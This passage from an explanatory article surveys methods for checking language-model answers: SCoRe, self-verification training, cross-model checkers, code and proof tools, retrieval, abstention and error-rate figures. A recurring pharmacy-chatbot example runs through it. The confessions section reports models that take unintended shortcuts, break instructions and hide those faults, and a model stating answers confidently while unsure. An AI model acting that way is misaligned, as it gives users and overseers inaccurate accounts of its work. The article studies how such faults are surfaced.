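| Harm rate | 30% | 2% |

SCoRe mostly taught the model to stop changing right answers to wrong ones, and made it only slightly better at fixing wrong answers. The 23-point rise in second-attempt accuracy also overstates the value of revising. When the same model was trained to answer only once, its first attempt reached 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points higher and took about twice the computation. However, SCoRe did beat voting with the same total number of solutions, which prompted self-correction usually fails to do. Voting on 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4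 points, while generating 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

### Training a model only to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correctly labeling their own solutions as right or wrong, but not for solving the problems. Every training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so labeling every solution "right" would be correct only half the time. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same mathematics problems, with results averaged over six tests.

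| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to judge solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. But training the smallest model to solve problems raised its accuracy at judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 45.9%, while training it to judge raised that accuracy to 62.3%. For the largest model, the two kinds of training led to judging accuracies less than one point apart, so ordinary training may teach bigger models more about judging.

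Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best average, 40.3%. Better judgement also made voting slightly more accurate when the votes were combined with the smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions. On one 30-problem test, the gain was 3.4 points, which is only one more right answer.

Both training methods need problems with answers that a program can check. Researchers tested them mainly on mathematics, and also tested SCoRe on some programming. A model might learn to be more careful in general this way, but practice in judging answers won't teach it a drug interaction that was missing from its training text.

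### Asking a different model

A second model may know things the first doesn't, and it has no draft of its own to defend. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models that checked their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated ones. They measured how much a system would gain if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

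gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

A checker that accepts many wrong answers improves accuracy only a little, even if it rarely rejects a right one. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or 82%, a gain of 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 28 of the wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

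Models gained most when an unrelated model checked their solutions, less when a related model did, and least when they checked their own. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions when these resembled what they would have written. Training for reasoning made Qwen models better at checking unrelated models but worse at checking themselves. One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while writing a solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families.

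Part of the advantage of unrelated checkers may come from how Lu and colleagues averaged the results. A strong model has little to gain from checking itself because its accuracy is already high, while the unrelated models it checks include much weaker ones with more room to improve. A fairer comparison would keep the answering model the same and change only the checker. The link between similarity and wrongly accepted answers still suggests a real bias, and it fits Tan and colleagues' finding that different models often repeat different errors.

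Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles and least on questions of fact. For example, a second model would catch the chatbot's mistake about Selmoxin only if that model had learned about the interaction.

### Looking outside the model

Models struggle with some questions that a program can answer easily. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", its output was 2 or 3 every time, although there is one. A vote among these answers could not have produced the right one, but one line of code can count the letters. Running code would also have caught GPT-4's error in giving 13 × 745 as 9677.

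For software, a system can run the model's program and report which tests fail. The report has to give the model enough information to fix the code. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which even strong models failed to repair their code when they saw the test cases but not the expected results. A program that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tested.

Proof checkers provide the strongest guarantee. These programs accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the model's confidence and writing style make no difference. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form these programs can check in 30 hours. A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so someone who leaves a condition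 out of a theorem can get a valid proof of the wrong claim.

Most everyday questions have no such test, so the best available check is to look up the answer. The system retrieves the Corvatine label, and the model compares its draft with the label. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines retrieval with check questions because those questions may confirm a wrong answer when the model has no outside data.

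Retrieval helped with very rare facts in an early comparison. In the biography tests by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the search-based service PerplexityAI did better on these facts, which a model is most likely to lack, than Llama 65B with check questions. Overall, though, PerplexityAI got only 61.6% of its facts right, compared with 71.4% for Llama. Its biographies were much longer, with about 25 correct facts each compared with Llama's nine.

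Retrieval passes on the errors in its sources. If the label is out of date, even a careful comparison with it will confirm the wrong dose. A search can also confirm a mistake by finding the pharmacy chatbot's own saved note, another chatbot's article, or a Google Scholar entry for an invented paper.

### Why tests discourage "I don't know"

Abstaining requires only a sign that the model lacks the right answer. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each can answer 60 correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

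| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with 1 point per right answer | Score if wrong answers also lose 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that gave 30 false answers ranks first. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for false claims can't outweigh these, so the main tests themselves should stop penalising models for declining to answer.

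OpenAI's own models show the same trade-off. Republic World (2025) describes the company's comparison of two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right. The older o4-mini did slightly better but got 75% wrong, so it can't have been right on more than 25%. Guessing raised its accuracy by at most three points and produced far more false answers.

A chatbot could also give its answer but say that it is unsure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), however, models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, and they also hedged 11.1% of their right ones. On those figures, hedging would not be much use as a filter, because withholding every hedged answer would lower the error rate among the remaining answers only from about 44% to 40%.

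Some of those questions left out information needed to answer them. When a model answered instead of asking what the user meant, it was wrong 52% of the time. Only 5.7% of these answers began by stating an assumption or pointing out the missing information. For the pharmacy, asking "Which other medicines does your father take?" may be better than guessing or refusing to answer.

### How often recent models are wrong

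Published error rates vary greatly with the questions asked and are lowest for prompts that resemble ordinary conversations. Aigazine reports these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which describes the company's tests of the model.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
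| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Because a reply contains many claims, an error rate below 1% per claim can still leave a major error in about one reply in 17. An AI grader with web access looked for the errors, so the figures leave out any it missed.

Results are very different on deliberately hard questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 fields of economic importance. The other 30% or so includes both wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer. In a test across 12 languages, which used facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the model gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the models compared.

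Newer models don't always abstain more. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A test that counted only right answers would rank it above Mythos 5.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's best score across its effort settings. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

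### Training models to confess

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. The model's uncertainty is a useful signal, but in these cases the user never sees it. One way to reveal it is to ask the model for a separate report after the answer.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to the researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), the report earns a reward only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so the model has less reason to hide the fault. They compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in and keep its original reward.

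A confession counts as self-checking only if the system checks it before showing the answer. The pharmacy's software could hold back any reply whose confession reported that the model had not looked up the label. This would catch skipped steps and answers the model identifies as guesses, but not errors it does not detect. The model would also still be rewarded for bad answers, so the check makes faults easier to find but does not reduce the incentive to produce them.

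### What the checks cost

After the draft, the most thorough version of Chain-of-Verification makes two requests for each fact, plus one to write the questions and one to rewrite the answer. A biography with five facts would need 12 requests, although the system can run many of them at the same time. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a 300-token draft costs 1.2 cents. If the checks produced another 1,500 tokens, they would add 6 cents, plus a smaller charge for the text the model reads.

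Delay may matter more than money, because someone waiting at a pharmacy counter might give up before the answer starts. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* measured a wait of nearly four minutes before the first word of an answer at the model's highest effort setting.

These experiments used different tests and models, so we can't use their results to rank the methods, but they do show how many errors remained after each one.

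| Check | Extra work | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions about each fact | About two requests per fact | 29% of facts in the biographies were wrong |
| Finding the faulty step, without an answer key | Repeated rounds of judging and rewriting | 89% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong |
| SCoRe | Training on problems with known answers, then a second attempt each time | 36% of the mathematics problems were wrong |
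| Withholding hedged answers | Almost none | 75% of the wrong answers got through |

For the question about Selmoxin, looking up the drug's label takes one search and a short comparison. That would probably be less work than most of these checks, and it would give the model the fact it was missing.
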